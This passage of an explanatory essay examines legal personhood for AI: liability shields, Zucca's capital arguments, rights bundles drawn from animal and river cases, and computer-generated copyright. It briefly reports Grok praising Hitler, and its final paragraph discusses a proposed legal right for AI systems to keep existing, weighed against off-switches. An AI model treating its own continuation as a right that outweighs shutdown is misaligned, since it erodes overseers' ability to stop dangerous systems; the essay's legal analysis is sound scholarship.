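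Opponents also see AI personhood as a way for companies to avoid paying for harm. Brakel (2026) warns in *Should AIs be people too?*, written for Aguirre's institute, that a firm could set up an AI entity, let it take risks the firm would not take itself, and abandon it when things go wrong. Pasquale (2024), writing with Abeba Birhane and Jelle van Dijk in *Debunking Robot Rights Metaphysically, Ethically, and Legally*, compares robot rights with corporate rights, which they blame for weakening workers, consumers and voters. The public seems to agree with the opponents for now. Brakel cites a June 2026 poll in which 77 percent of registered American voters wanted AI always to be a tool under human control, and 11 percent thought advanced systems should eventually be eligible for rights or personhood.

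*Tool or Colleague?* answers Solum, Chopra and White. It argues that people credit software with a mind because humans designed it to serve human purposes, so its apparent intentions are really human ones. The essay also distinguishes AI from rivers, for which Christopher Stone wanted legal rights so that people could protect something they valued. Many arguments for AI personhood rest instead on how AI seems to behave. The essay quotes the philosopher Mary Midgley, who thought that nobody could treat the same thing as both a tool and a colleague.

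*Humans Have Rights. Machines Do Not* (Stanger and Schneier, 2026) shows that companies sometimes try to do this. Elon Musk's company xAI told a federal court in 2026 that Grok's answers are protected speech and that building the chatbot involves expressive choices at every step. But when Grok praised Hitler in 2025, xAI blamed a code update it described as independent of the model, and the apology appeared under Grok's name. This is a strong reason to be suspicious when an AI company asks for legal status for its product. It does not rule out a limited status designed by others, since courts have let people sue ships, which are also tools, for centuries.

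### Cheap copies and shared mistakes

Claudio Zucca, of the European Investment Bank, asks what would happen to victims if each AI entity were liable only up to the value of its own assets. He argues that requiring every entity to hold some capital would not protect them, because an owner can create new entities at almost no cost. Legal Theory Blog's *Zucca on Personhood for AI Entities* (2026) reproduces his summary.

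Suppose a law makes each entity hold $1,000 for every AI agent it runs. A company that puts 1,000 agents in one entity must set aside $1 million, so a victim with a $500,000 claim can collect in full. If the company instead creates 1,000 entities with one agent each, it sets aside the same total, but the victim can collect only from the entity that harmed him, which has $1,000. Requiring at least ten agents in each entity would raise that to only $10,000.

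The other problem is that many entities may run on the same model. An insurer can cover thousands of drivers because they rarely all crash on the same day, but a thousand agents built on one model can all make the same mistake at once. The developer is the one who could prevent this, but under current rules it pays for only a small fraction of the harm. Zucca compares it to a bank that packages loans and sells them to investors. Regulators make such a bank keep at least 5 percent of the risk. Zucca calculates that an AI developer should keep nearly all of the loss that the businesses using its model cannot pay.

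Capital rules like those for insurers can also miss rare disasters. A 99.5 percent standard requires enough money to survive all but the worst year in 200. A shared flaw with a one in 500 chance of causing a disaster each year can fall outside that standard, so removing it may not reduce the capital a developer must hold.

Zucca leaves open the possibility of limited liability for AI entities, but he would add together the liabilities of all entities under common control, make developers pay for defects in their models, and require them to hold capital for that purpose. These changes would probably work, but they would remove much of the reason for creating the entities, since the company behind them would have to pay anyway. An entity might still be useful as a single defendant that a victim could sue.

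### Four things a legislature could grant separately

*A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* (Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues, 2025), written mostly by Google DeepMind researchers, suggests treating personhood as a set of rights and responsibilities that societies can separate and assign as needed. The failed cases show which parts have caused difficulty.

The whales, the macaque Naruto and the horse Justice most needed the capacity to sue. A legislature could provide it by naming who may sue on the nonhuman's behalf. New Zealand did this for the Whanganui River in 2017, in a settlement with the Māori people of the river. The act, as quoted by Quartz, gives the river "all the rights, powers, duties, and liabilities of a legal person". Two guardians act for it, one chosen by the Māori tribes and one by the Crown. Naming guardians settles who may act for the nonhuman, the question that defeated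 PETA when judges found its connection to Naruto too weak. An AI system would need the same arrangement, but its developer is an obvious candidate for guardian and also an obvious defendant. Similar efforts have followed the river's recognition. Jacobin's *Giving Rights to Robots Is a Bad Idea* (2026) describes a 2026 New Zealand bill to make whales legal persons, and the recognition of the Colorado River as a legal person by Native American tribes.

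The macaque's case was the only main case in which a nonhuman would have owned something. A legislature that agreed with Thaler would not need to let machines own anything, because it could give the rights in a machine's output directly to a human. Britain has done this since 1988 by giving 50 years of copyright in a computer-generated work to whoever arranged for it to be made. The British government kept the rule after a consultation in 2022 because it saw no evidence of harm. In December 2024 it consulted again and leaned towards abolishing the rule unless someone could show that it encouraged new work. Only Parliament can repeal the rule, and if it did, nobody would own a British work that a machine had made alone, as is already the case in the United States.

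None of the failed cases asked for the third option, which is liability backed by assets. The closest is Tommy's, which the court decided on whether a chimpanzee could bear duties. A legislature could give an AI system a duty to pay, as it does with corporations, by requiring it to hold money that victims could claim. But this would raise all of Zucca's problems, and mandatory insurance is a simpler way to get victims paid. Most places require drivers to carry insurance without making cars legal persons, and legislators could require the same of anyone who operates an AI agent. Baeyaert argues that liability rules do not depend on personhood, and would accept at most a limited legal recognition of AI that leaves humans ultimately liable. Some states have already made this choice by passing nonpersonhood statutes. Utah's definition covers a person's obligations as well as its rights, so the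 state would probably have to change its law before an AI system could owe anyone money.

A legislature can give an entity many legal powers without protecting it for its own sake. A corporation can sue, own a factory and go bankrupt, but its shareholders may dissolve it whenever they like. The elephants, by contrast, needed protection from harmful confinement and had no use for property. Cruelty laws already protect many animals without letting them sue, and legislators could pass a similar law for AI systems if they became convinced that some of these systems can suffer. The law could forbid certain kinds of treatment and leave enforcement to prosecutors.

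Protection from being switched off would be the most contentious protection for AI systems. *AI Rights with an Off-Switch* (Alexander and Simon, 2026) argues that American law could require an off-switch even for an AI system with a fundamental right to go on existing. Courts already balance one person's rights against danger to others, and suspending a system can be reversible if its operator saves its weights and current state. Permanent deletion would be harder to justify. The argument answers the fear that any right for AI would make it impossible to stop a dangerous system. But the paper also calls for procedural safeguards, and a hearing takes time, so the law would have to let the operator suspend the system before the hearing.
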